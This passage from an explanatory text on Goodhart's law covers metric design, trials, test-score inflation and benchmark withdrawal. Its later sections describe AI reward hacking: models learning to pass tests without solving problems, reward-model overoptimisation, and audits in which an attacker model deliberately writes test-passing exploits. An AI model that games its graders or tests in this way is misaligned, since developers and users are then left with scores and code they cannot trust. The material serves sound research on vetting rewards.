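Design options can reduce the conflicts, but someone still has to choose. The table gives invented scores, from 1 (poor) to 5 (good), for the support company's three candidate metrics.

| Criterion | Cases closed | Rating straight after contact | Cases not reopened in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Immediacy | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Simplicity | 5 | 4 | 4 |
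| Fairness | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Resistance to manipulation | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total, equal weights** | **15** | **17** | **18** |
| **Total, immediacy counted three times** | **25** | **27** | **22** |

The number of cases closed scores 1 for resistance to manipulation because anyone can close a case with a click. Ratings score 2 because staff can ask only satisfied customers to rate them, or offer refunds to win approval. Staff could game the 30-day measure by telling customers to open a new case instead of reopening the old one, but the company can catch this by searching for repeat contacts about the same problem.

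With equal weights, the 30-day measure comes first, by 18 points to 17. This shows only that the choice is close, because the lead disappears if the weight on immediacy rises to 1⅓, or if the scorer gives the 30-day measure a 3 for fairness instead of a 4. Counting immediacy three times moves the measure from first place to last.

The company should therefore base the weights on the situation and fix them before it scores the candidates. Otherwise, a manager who already wants to use ratings can choose weights that give ratings the highest score. Manheim gives some guidance on which criteria matter most. Private businesses often need more immediacy, while public authorities need more resistance to corruption and more fairness. Simplicity matters more when the metric has to motivate people who aren't experts. Resistance to manipulation matters more when the rewards are large or people have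 to take part.

### Minimum standards and weighted sums

Adding up scores assumes that a strength on one criterion can make up for a weakness on another, which isn't always true. Suppose someone proposes basing the bonus on length of service, which scores 1 for validity, 3 for fairness and 5 for everything else. Its total of 19 beats all three candidates, even though length of service is a very poor indicator of whether customers' problems get solved.

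A minimum standard prevents this. If the company requires a score of at least 3 for validity, it rejects length of service and cases closed. If it also requires at least 3 for resistance to manipulation, it rejects customer ratings, leaving only the 30-day measure, however much weight it gives to immediacy.

Minimum standards have their own problems. They treat a 2 and a 3 as completely different, even when reasonable people could disagree about which one a metric deserves. They may reject a metric that falls slightly short on one criterion and is excellent on the rest. Someone who wants a particular metric to pass also has a reason to inflate its score, though having several people score the candidates separately makes this harder.

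It makes sense for the company to combine the two methods by setting minimums for the criteria where failure would defeat the metric's purpose or hurt someone, then using a weighted sum to choose among the candidates that pass. Validity nearly always needs a minimum. Resistance to manipulation needs one when the easiest way to game the metric would seriously harm people, as it did the English eye patients. Cost and simplicity usually belong in the weighted sum, since people can often tolerate a slightly expensive or complicated metric.

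If the company also required a score of at least 3 for immediacy, none of the candidates would pass. That would be a reason to reconsider how it plans to use the metric before lowering any standard. Staff need quick feedback to improve, but the bonus doesn't have to depend on the same number. The company could show staff their customer ratings every day with no reward attached and pay the bonus on cases that stay closed. It would still have to keep managers from using the ratings in promotion decisions, or staff would start to game the ratings as well.

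### When to have no metric

If no candidate passes after these changes, the company can decide not to pay for measured performance. Manheim thinks this is right when measurement costs more than the improvement is worth, or when the metric distorts behaviour more than it serves the goal.

Suppose that without a bonus each support worker closes 100 cases a week and solves 80 of them. With a bonus for closing cases, each worker closes 120 but solves only 72. The metric rises by 20%, while the number of solved cases falls by 10%. The bonus is also unfair to a conscientious colleague who still closes 100 cases and solves 80, but earns less than the others.

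Rewards can do harm even if nobody games them. They may attract people who care more about the money than the work, and discourage people who were already motivated. Manheim cites research by Rasul and colleagues, some of it on the Nigerian civil service, which found that officials were more effective when they had more autonomy. Manheim also quotes the historian Jerry Muller's warning that "not all problems are soluble, and even fewer are soluble by metrics."

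Daniel Davies goes further in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, a blog post about Goodhart's law. He argues that a manager who worries about whether people will game a metric should probably change how the work is organised. Davies draws on the British management theorist Stafford Beer, who wanted managers to agree with each unit on what it would produce and what resources it could use, then let the unit decide how to do the work. On this view, Goodhart's law applies to proxies but not to direct measures of inputs and outputs. For example, a vaccination programme that targets smallpox cases can still measure its success by the number of cases.

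The support company could try this by making each team permanently responsible for its own group of customers, with a fixed budget. A team that closed a case without solving it would then have to spend its own time dealing with the same annoyed customer again. This removes much of the benefit of careless work without requiring a bonus formula.

But Davies's distinction between proxies and outputs seems too sharp. A reader of the post objected that officials can count only the smallpox cases that are detected and reported, so they could lower the count by testing less. Similarly, English ambulance staff falsified response times even though response time was close to the output the government wanted. The approach also needs a measurable output, which education often lacks. Davies concedes that hardly any manager can solve a problem by reorganising and delegating to people they completely trust.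 For everyone else, Davies recommends using several overlapping measures, replacing them regularly, and treating a bad result as a reason to investigate rather than to reward or punish.

Having no metric also carries risks, which are easy to overlook because nobody records the failures. Harold Shipman went on killing patients for a decade after statistical monitoring could have identified him. Waiting times rose in Wales while they fell in England, where hospitals had published targets. Managers who decide pay without figures may also favour their friends, and someone who loses out will have little evidence to support an objection.

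Managers can drop the reward and still measure performance. Manheim suggests that an employer could use performance figures to find out who is doing well and who is falling behind, and ask the strongest staff to help the weakest. Figures can also help managers spot a problem, even when they don't show its cause. The support company could phone 50 randomly chosen customers each month to ask whether their problem was solved. If the share who say yes falls, managers can read the cases and talk to staff to find out why.

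## Trial runs and rules for withdrawing a metric

A metric can pass every check on paper and still fail in use, because people have little reason to game a score until something depends on it. Pre-gaming can identify the likely ways to game a metric but gives little indication of how many people will use them. In the Nairobi phone experiment, even a model based on measured costs greatly overestimated the effect of gaming on the standard rule. The designer eventually has to offer a reward to find out what it does, preferably in only a few places at first.

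### Where inspection falls short

Daniel Koretz argued in Education Week (2008) that even a test that closely matches the curriculum can produce inflated scores. Teachers may neglect important material that the test leaves out. They can also prepare pupils for its content, format and scoring, which tend to be predictable. Someone who inspected a single year's paper would see neither problem, because the neglect happens in classrooms and the predictability shows only over several years.

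*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of the research on inflated scores, blames lax test security rather than the rewards. A trial could help settle this by varying the reward and the security separately. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores*, recommended attainable targets, several measures and more professional judgement, but thought better alternatives would need experiments and rigorous evaluation.

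### The stages of a trial

Suppose the support company from the earlier example has 40 teams and wants to pay a bonus for cases that customers don't reopen within 30 days. Its held-out measure is a telephone survey in which customers say whether their problem was solved.

1. For several months, the company calculates the metric without attaching any consequences to it. This exposes missing data and shows how noisy the metric is and how closely it normally moves with the survey.
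2. The company picks 20 teams at random and offers them the bonus. It keeps measuring the other 20, who get no bonus.
3. It compares the two groups on both the metric and the survey.

The results might look like this.

| | Cases that stay closed, before and after | Customers who say the problem was solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Teams with the bonus | 70% → 80% | 64% → 67% |
| Teams without the bonus | 70% → 72% | 64% → 65% |
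| Effect of the bonus | 8 points | 2 points |

If the two measures rose and fell together point for point in the first stage, a real improvement of 8 points should have raised the survey score by about 8 points. About 6 of the 8 points probably came from something other than better service. Without the second group, the company would also have credited the bonus with the 2-point rise that happened anyway.

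The 2-point effect on the survey could still be due to chance. If the change in a team's survey result typically varies by 5 points for unrelated reasons, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −1 to 5. This range excludes 8, but it includes zero, so the trial doesn't show that the bonus helped customers. The company would need about 100 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true effect of 2 points.

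The trial should use the full reward, because a token bonus may produce neither the extra effort nor the gaming. In most of the Chicago districts, for example, the smaller cash reward did little. A short trial can also miss gaming that spreads slowly, as honest staff notice others getting away with it. The company could therefore leave a few teams without the bonus for a year or two after the general launch, for comparison.

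### Kentucky's two tests

Kentucky made a new state test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), the centre of its 1990 school reform. Schools that improved enough could earn bonuses for their teachers, and those that didn't could face outside intervention. In 1995 a national panel concluded that the state had tried to do "too much, too fast" and was spending a lot of time patching up problems (Education Week, 1995). The test was also expensive, with one estimate for 1995–96, cited by the Hoover Institution, starting at $120 million.

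White's *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (1997) reported score gains in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Koretz and Sheila Barron set out to learn how much of this improvement was real.

Kentucky pupils also took part in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a sample of pupils in each state. A similar RAND study, *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, explains that NAEP is a good benchmark because it reflects national standards and schools aren't under the same pressure to raise their scores on it. Between 1992 and 1994, Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS but fell slightly on NAEP. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that the two should have moved more or less together, and that NAEP showed the state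 gains "were bogus".

In a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), Kentucky teachers gave test preparation and familiarity with the test much more credit than improved knowledge for the first gains in their schools. The state could have asked teachers what explained the gains before it paid any bonuses.

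*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared state tests with NAEP across the country from 2009 to 2024, leaving out the pandemic years. It found a persistent but modest gap, with state scores rising on average 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. Two earlier studies of fewer states had put the gap at 0.08. Teaching to the test or cheating may explain some of the gap, but the tests also cover different material, so the gap isn't a pure measure of gaming.

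One state's NAEP results can't reliably measure a gap this small. NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade. Even with a simple random sample of that size, the change between two rounds would have a standard error of about 0.03, and drawing the pupils from about 100 schools makes the error larger. Reardon and colleagues estimate that only about half of the variation between states in two-year NAEP trends reflects real differences. They had to pool hundreds of trends to measure the average gap precisely.

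A held-out measure can go wrong in other ways. School Reform News' *Can Americans Trust Their National Report Card?* describes concerns that some states' NAEP scores, including Kentucky's, had risen because schools excluded weaker pupils. Scores also depend on effort, and pupils have little reason to try hard on a test that doesn't count. The $20 reward in Chicago raised scores by more than 0.05 standard deviations within the hour, so a small change in effort between rounds could hide a gap or create one.

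A held-out measure can also show that a reward worked. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required every state to hold schools accountable for test results. The economist Dee used NAEP, a held-out measure, to compare score trends in states that already had such policies with trends in states that didn't. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade maths scores by 0.22 standard deviations, but there was no evidence of a gain in reading. State test scores alone couldn't have shown this difference between maths and reading as convincingly.

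### Testing metrics on past experiments

A company that has already run many experiments can reject some metrics before a live trial. *Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) describes how Bing did this. Bing's method relies on people's verdicts about old experiments, unlike a surrogate index, which predicts a later outcome.

Bing's staff first assembled a set of more than 100 experiments from different parts of the search engine, including tests of changes with known bugs and of changes that existing metrics had misjudged. For each experiment, its owner and a panel of analysts decided whether the change had been good or bad for users. They looked at user studies and feedback as well as metrics, because labels based only on the existing metrics would have favoured those metrics. They also didn't judge a change by whether Bing had released it, because Bing released some changes for technical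 reasons and tested some good ideas in versions it never released.

An analyst with a new metric then calculates it for every experiment and makes two checks:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of experiments in which the metric moved by more than chance would explain.
- *Label agreement* is the share in which it moved by more than chance and in the direction of the label.

Several plausible metrics did badly.

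| Candidate | Result on the past experiments |
|---|---|
| More queries per user is better | Fewer queries agreed with the labels more often |
| More sessions per user is better | Lowest agreement of the common metrics, because it rarely moved |
| Faster page loading and other system measures | Moved often, but agreed poorly with the labels |
| Time to a user's first click | Counting only clicks followed by at least 30 seconds away from Bing tripled the agreement and nearly doubled the sensitivity |
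| Raising that 30-second threshold to 60 | No better on any of five metrics |

The result for sessions per user is surprising, since Bing had made it a key part of its criterion for judging experiments. Dmitriev and Wu don't dispute that satisfied users come back more often, but a valid metric can still be too insensitive to guide a team's work. Few changes to a search engine alter people's habits enough to show up within a short experiment, so a team trying to increase sessions per user would hardly ever learn whether it was succeeding.

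Bing mostly counted agreements and ignored disagreements, so a metric that was right in 40 experiments and wrong in 30 would rank above one that was right in 35 and never wrong. Dmitriev and Wu say that disagreements usually have known causes and that analysts can detect them from other metrics. Ignoring disagreements may be good enough when an analyst reads several metrics together. It is much riskier when a team's bonus depends on one of them, because the team has a reason to look for changes that raise that metric when they shouldn't.

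Past experiments also can't show how people will respond to a new reward. If analysts try dozens of metrics on the same 100 experiments, some will do well by luck. They could guard against this by setting aside a third of the labelled experiments for a final check. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2024), who worked on search at Microsoft, add that researchers usually judge search metrics by sensitivity and validity, but that a metric needs many other qualities to be practical for a company.

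### A statistic to watch after launch

Once the reward is in place, the designer can track the *rolling correlation*, calculated from only the most recent observations, between the metric and the held-out measure. Suppose the support company surveys enough customers each month to make sampling error negligible.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
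| Cases that stay closed (%) | 70 | 72 | 71 | 74 | 73 | 75 | 77 | 79 | 80 | 82 | 83 | 85 |
| Customers who say the problem was solved (%) | 60 | 62 | 62 | 64 | 63 | 65 | 65 | 64 | 65 | 63 | 64 | 62 |

With a six-month window, the correlation is 0.98 for months 1–6, 0.55 for months 4–9 and −0.83 for months 7–12. Customers stopped benefiting after month 6, but three months later the correlation was still moderately positive because the window included months 4–6.

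Six observations are also far too few for a reliable estimate. If the true correlation were a strong 0.7, six independent observations could easily give an estimate anywhere from −0.26 to 0.96. With 128 observations the range narrows to 0.60–0.78, but collecting them at one a month would take more than ten years. The company would do better to compare its 40 teams with each other, which gives it 40 pairs of figures every month.

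The correlation has a blind spot too. If the metric rises by 4, 8 and then 12 points while the survey rises by 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though customers see only a quarter of the improvement. The designer should therefore also track the gap between the two:

gap = rise in the metric − *α* × rise in the held-out measure.

Here *α* is the number of points the metric moved for each point the held-out measure moved during an early period when the designer trusted both. In the table, *α* is about 1.04 for the first six months. By month 12 the metric had risen by 15 points and the survey by 2, so the gap was about 13 points.

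Both statistics come from *Better Call Reward* (2026), in which Sahoo and Shenk deliberately trained a language model on a bad metric. The model answered yes-or-no legal questions, and its reward depended only on citations, legal jargon and length. Its answers grew until they reached the length limit, and most ended without a yes or no. The reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%.

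The rolling correlation between reward and correctness, over a window of 128, ended at −0.02. It had stayed near zero throughout training, so it showed that the two were unrelated but not when the answers got worse. Testing the model periodically gave a clearer warning. Accuracy on a separate set of 84 questions was 50% after 15 of the 476 training steps, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, while the reward was rising.

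These early results also cast doubt on the gap statistic. Sahoo and Shenk calculated *α* from the first tenth of training, assuming that the reward and correctness were still moving together, but accuracy fell by a third during that period.

Their held-out score, which gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, also had a weakness. Before training, the model got 50% right and 40% wrong, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards it got about 7% right and 4% wrong, for an average of 0.03. The model had nearly stopped answering, but the drop looks small on a scale from −1 to 1. A designer should calculate what the held-out score would be if people gave up on the task altogether.

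Sahoo and Shenk also tried a warning score based on the same features as the reward, and it rose to its maximum along with those features. They conclude that a check has to be structurally independent of the score it monitors. The study used one model and one training run, but the point also applies to testing people, where a second test in the same format as the first would share most of the first test's score inflation.

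### What to decide before launch

Manheim advises designers to set a date or interval for routine reviews and to list the events that would trigger an earlier one. It also helps to decide in advance who can withdraw the metric and how a withdrawal would affect people's pay. The support company's plan might look like this.

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Routine review | Six months after launch, then every year |
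| Triggers for an early review | The metric rises by 5 points in a quarter without a rise in the survey; an audit confirms gaming; the company changes its case-tracking software |
| Who may withdraw the metric | A senior manager outside the support department, whose own bonus doesn't depend on it |
| What replaces it | A flat bonus equal to last year's average, while the company goes on measuring both |

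A trigger should start an investigation rather than cancel the metric automatically, because some alarms will be false. A monthly check with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 46% chance of producing at least one in a year. But if the metric could be hurting people, the manager should be able to suspend payments during the investigation.

Kentucky's experience shows why these matters are hard to settle later. Education Week (1998) obtained a draft report whose authors said they would be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" until the state changed the test. Following this advice would have made teachers wait at least two more years for money they had been promised, and some educators warned that it could damage the programme's credibility. If the state had announced from the start that payments depended on an outside check, a delay would have been easier to defend.

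### How OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. A model solves a task if its code passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and removed those they thought were flawed. It became a standard measure of progress that developers reported when they released new models.

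OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts.

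They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. Many tests required details missing from the instructions, such as a particular function name, and so rejected code that worked. A model that passed every task except the faulty ones would score about 84%, barely above the best score at the time.

The other problem was that the tasks and their solutions were public, so models could have seen them in training. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the instructions for at least some tasks. One of OpenAI's models had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve fairly. This is good evidence that training had contaminated the scores, though it doesn't show by how many points.

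OpenAI gave specific reasons for its decision and published examples that others could check. It was also a competitor on the benchmark it withdrew, which is a reason to prefer an outside judge, but readers don't have to trust its motives to assess the faults it described. The weakest part of the decision was the recommended replacement, SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of tasks from similar sources, on which OpenAI had found much less contamination.

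In July OpenAI retracted this recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of its 731 tasks were broken. Many had the same faults as before, and some had tests so weak that incomplete solutions could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

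The second audit took a lot of work, with five engineers reviewing each suspicious task, but OpenAI already knew from the first audit what kinds of fault to look for. Checking even 50 random tasks before February's announcement would probably have revealed the problem, since a sample of that size will contain about 15 broken tasks if 30% of all tasks are broken. A designer who has to withdraw a metric quickly can do so without naming a replacement, and can put any later replacement through the same vetting as the original.

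## Vetting the scores that AI models are trained on

Weak tests do more harm in training than in a benchmark. In a benchmark they produce a misleading score, but a model trained against them learns to produce whatever passes them.

### How a score becomes a target

In reinforcement learning, the developer needs a score for every answer the model gives. When a program can check the result, as with a bug fix, the score comes from a *grader*, which is a program, test suite or model that decides whether an AI system completed a task. For open-ended requests, such as advice, the score usually comes from a *reward model*. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the reward model to give the preferred answer the higher score. Under the usual formula, a lead of one point means people would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

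As in the GPT-4o update, training then makes the model's high-scoring answers more likely, so the score is now a target.

A model in training tries far more routes to a high score than a workforce does. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained a small model on programming problems for 40 steps, with 16 answers to each of 16 prompts per step, or 10,240 answers in all. Forty employees who each tried one new approach a week would need almost five years to try as many. An employee who finds a loophole may decide not to use it, or may keep it quiet. Training reinforces any answer that scores well, even by luck, and the change affects everything the model writes afterwards. At the start, about 24% of the model's answers passed the tests without solving the problem. With no further checks, the share in the last ten steps was 53%. Pre-gaming can still find the obvious loopholes,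 but people won't think of everything that thousands of attempts will turn up.

### The true score rises, then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic demonstration of what happens when training optimises too hard against a reward model. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so the researchers treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

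They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, the model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The researchers measured how far each method had moved from the original model by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer with the same probability and grows as they differ. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

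best-of-n: *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*).

*α* determines the early gain, and *β* determines how quickly further optimisation erodes it. The table uses the best-of-n formula with invented values, *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance (*d*) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
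| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

A developer who watched only the small reward model's score would see it rise throughout. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so the gold score fell more slowly. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but in this experiment the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the penalty may depend on their settings.

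Noise alone probably can't explain the fall. In the earlier hiring example, half of the top applicant's score was luck, yet applicants with higher scores were still better on average. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal failure, where the model's answers become unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

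The models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues expected their formulas might break down for models that could. Their gold score also leaves out any difference between what people choose in a comparison and what they want. The shape of the curve is still useful, but a developer shouldn't use their numbers to decide when to stop training a current model.

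### What later work changed

Some newer methods train directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, but this doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the attainable gain grows roughly in proportion to

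√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit, so letting the model move further is useless, and risky, once the data run out. More data helps slowly. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data by only about 12%. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the gold score.

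Developers can also collect fresh comparisons as the model changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this four times, retraining the reward model on the latest answers each time. Over-optimisation decreased, especially when they also kept all the earlier comparisons. But for most versions of the method the gains diminished after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained in every version.

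The true score doesn't always rise and then fall during optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that gives every answer 5 points too many will never mislead training, because it still ranks the answers correctly. Errors do harm when they favour the kinds of answer that optimisation makes more common.

Limiting the distance from the original model isn't a reliable safeguard either. Sahoo and Shenk's legal model lost a third of its accuracy early in training, while the KL divergence in their training log reached only about 0.007. That figure is approximate and may not be on the same scale as Gao and colleagues' distances. Still, Gao and colleagues had warned that a small, well-aimed change to a model can greatly alter its behaviour.

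Even a rising true score can be misleading. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of rewards for robots, describes training in which overall task success rose while one kind of failure became more common. Developers should therefore track known kinds of failure separately.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether any proxy is safe however strongly a model is trained to maximise it. They studied *policies*, rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. A proxy is *hackable* if it ranks some policy above another when the true reward ranks them the other way round. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

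They illustrate this with a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, it has eight possible policies, and the proxy never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Leaving out the kitchen does no harm because it is worth no more than either of the other rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic alone above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

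Now suppose the robot can also act at random. One policy always cleans only the attic. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The proxy that counts the attic and bedroom scores these policies 1 and 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9, so the proxy that was safe with eight policies is now hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general when the set of possible policies contains an *open set*, meaning a policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment to its probabilities. The only unhackable proxies are then those that rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score. The first kind requires the developer to get the goal exactly right, and the second is useless for training. Considering only policies that are close to the best, or almost free of randomness, doesn't help, because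 those sets also contain open sets.

The proof covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, but the condition resembles ordinary training, which slightly adjusts the probabilities a model assigns to words. With a finite list of policies, such as ten finished models, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, but the developer would need to know the true ranking to be sure they had found one.

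A hackable proxy won't necessarily cause harm, because the definition counts every pair that the proxy ranks wrongly, even if training would never find it or the difference is tiny. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition, under which hacking occurs only if the trained model does worse on the true reward than the model the developer started with. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that, under certain assumptions, a corrected proxy can't be hacked. The looser definition is more useful for vetting, since a developer can measure how good the starting model is and then try to estimate how far training can push a score before it does harm.

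### Testing a reward model before training

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the scores must also be spread out for training to work well.

Suppose a model gives four kinds of answer equally often and almost never writes nonsense. A developer can train it with either of two reward models.

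| Answer | How often the model gives it | Score from reward model A | Score from reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | Almost never | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | 25% | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| Fair | 25% | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| Good | 25% | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| Excellent | 25% | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Reward model A ranks all ten pairs correctly, while B wrongly ranks weak answers above fair ones. But A uses nearly all of its range to separate nonsense from everything else, and the model being trained rarely writes nonsense. Training usually raises or lowers an answer's probability according to how far its score is above or below the average. An excellent answer scores 0.015 above average with A and 0.475 above average with B. If true quality rises in equal steps from weak to excellent, the average quality of the answers initially improves 25 times as fast with B. The developer could take bigger training steps with A, but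 this would also magnify any noise in its scores.

Razin and colleagues prove that the minimum time needed for a given improvement grows as the variance of the scores shrinks. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum about ten times as long.

They also tested the idea on a small language model, treating a strong reward model's scores as the true ones. They trained five reward models on different data and made a sixth by compressing the range of the true scores without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but it improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the data, the true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of a reward model's scores and −0.28 with its accuracy on the language model's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations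 rest on very few reward models, one of which was designed to demonstrate the effect, so the negative figure doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. In longer training, inaccurate reward models stopped helping sooner, and some may eventually do harm.

A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on which answers it is tested on. One reward model correctly ranked 76% of pairs of answers in a standard dataset, but only 59% of pairs written by the language model it was going to train. The spread of scores also depends on which answers the language model tends to give, so the best reward model for one language model may not be the best for another.

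In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit to general benchmarks. Their test has 1,865 prompts, and on most of them the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. They also tried 113 reward models on best-of-n selection, where each model chose among 16 answers to each question in mathematics, coding and other subjects. Benchmark scores correlated with the results at 0.87, so the benchmark is a good guide for this use.

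The benchmark was a much weaker guide to training. Malik and colleagues trained one language model with 17 different reward models. Very low benchmark scores gave a rough warning of poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from about 50 to 68 worked about equally well. Results dropped sharply when the reward model had been built from a different starting model than the language model in training. They also dropped when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompt. Several of the benchmark's top scorers hardly improved the language model. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a good reward model to their own starting model.

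Before a long training run, a developer could have the model answer a few hundred prompts several times each and ask careful judges to rank some of the answers. This shows how accurate the reward model's scores are, and how much they vary, on the kind of answers it will score during training. The developer could then try best-of-n selection with increasing *n*, which can reveal over-optimisation without any training.

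### Auditing the graders for programming tasks

A test suite can only check what its writers thought of, though it seems more objective than a reward model. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often programming tasks accept incorrect code. The study first appeared in June 2026, and Rajan expanded it in November.

Rajan defines an *exploit* as a code change that passes a task's tests but behaves differently from the reference fix that the task's creators supply. A task is *hackable* if it accepts an exploit. To find exploits, Rajan asked an AI model, the attacker, for changes that would pass the tests without solving the problem. The June version stopped there and reported that 14 of 49 tasks (28.6%) from SWE-bench Verified were hackable.

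The November version compares every passing change with the true fix, first line by line and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. In three of the 14 tasks, the only changes that had passed were the true fix itself, so the rate fell to 11 of 49, or 22.4%. The mistake is easy to make because the shortest way to pass a test is sometimes to fix the bug. When a stronger attacker couldn't see any of the true fix, 31% of its supposed exploits were identical to it. (It may also have memorised some fixes in training, as OpenAI found with this benchmark.)

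| Tasks | Attacker | Hackable |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the true fix | 11 of 49 (22.4%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the true fix | 57.8% on average |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% on average |
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 23 of 100 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9 of 112 (8.0%) |
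| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 of 62 (3.2%) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 of 67 (1.5%) |

The first three rows show that a hackability rate means little unless the auditor also names the attacker. The last four rows used a different procedure, with about two attempts per task, so they can't be compared with the first three. The result for SWE-bench Pro V2 is still discouraging, because engineers had just spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks.

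Code can differ from the true fix and still be acceptable. When Rajan counts only differences on inputs that the task description mentions, the rates on SWE-bench Verified fall from 22.4% to 8.2% for the weaker attacker and from 57.8% to 21.8% for the stronger one.

Developers have already trained models on wrong fixes. SWE-smith published 5,016 records of AI agents' work that were used to train a coding model, each kept because the final code passed the tests. Rajan checked 873 of them. In 19.4%, the code behaved differently from the true fix on a case that the task described. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. Two reviewers agreed that 6.4% were wrong, and at least one of them objected to 10.5%. No person checked these verdicts.

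### Repairing a grader

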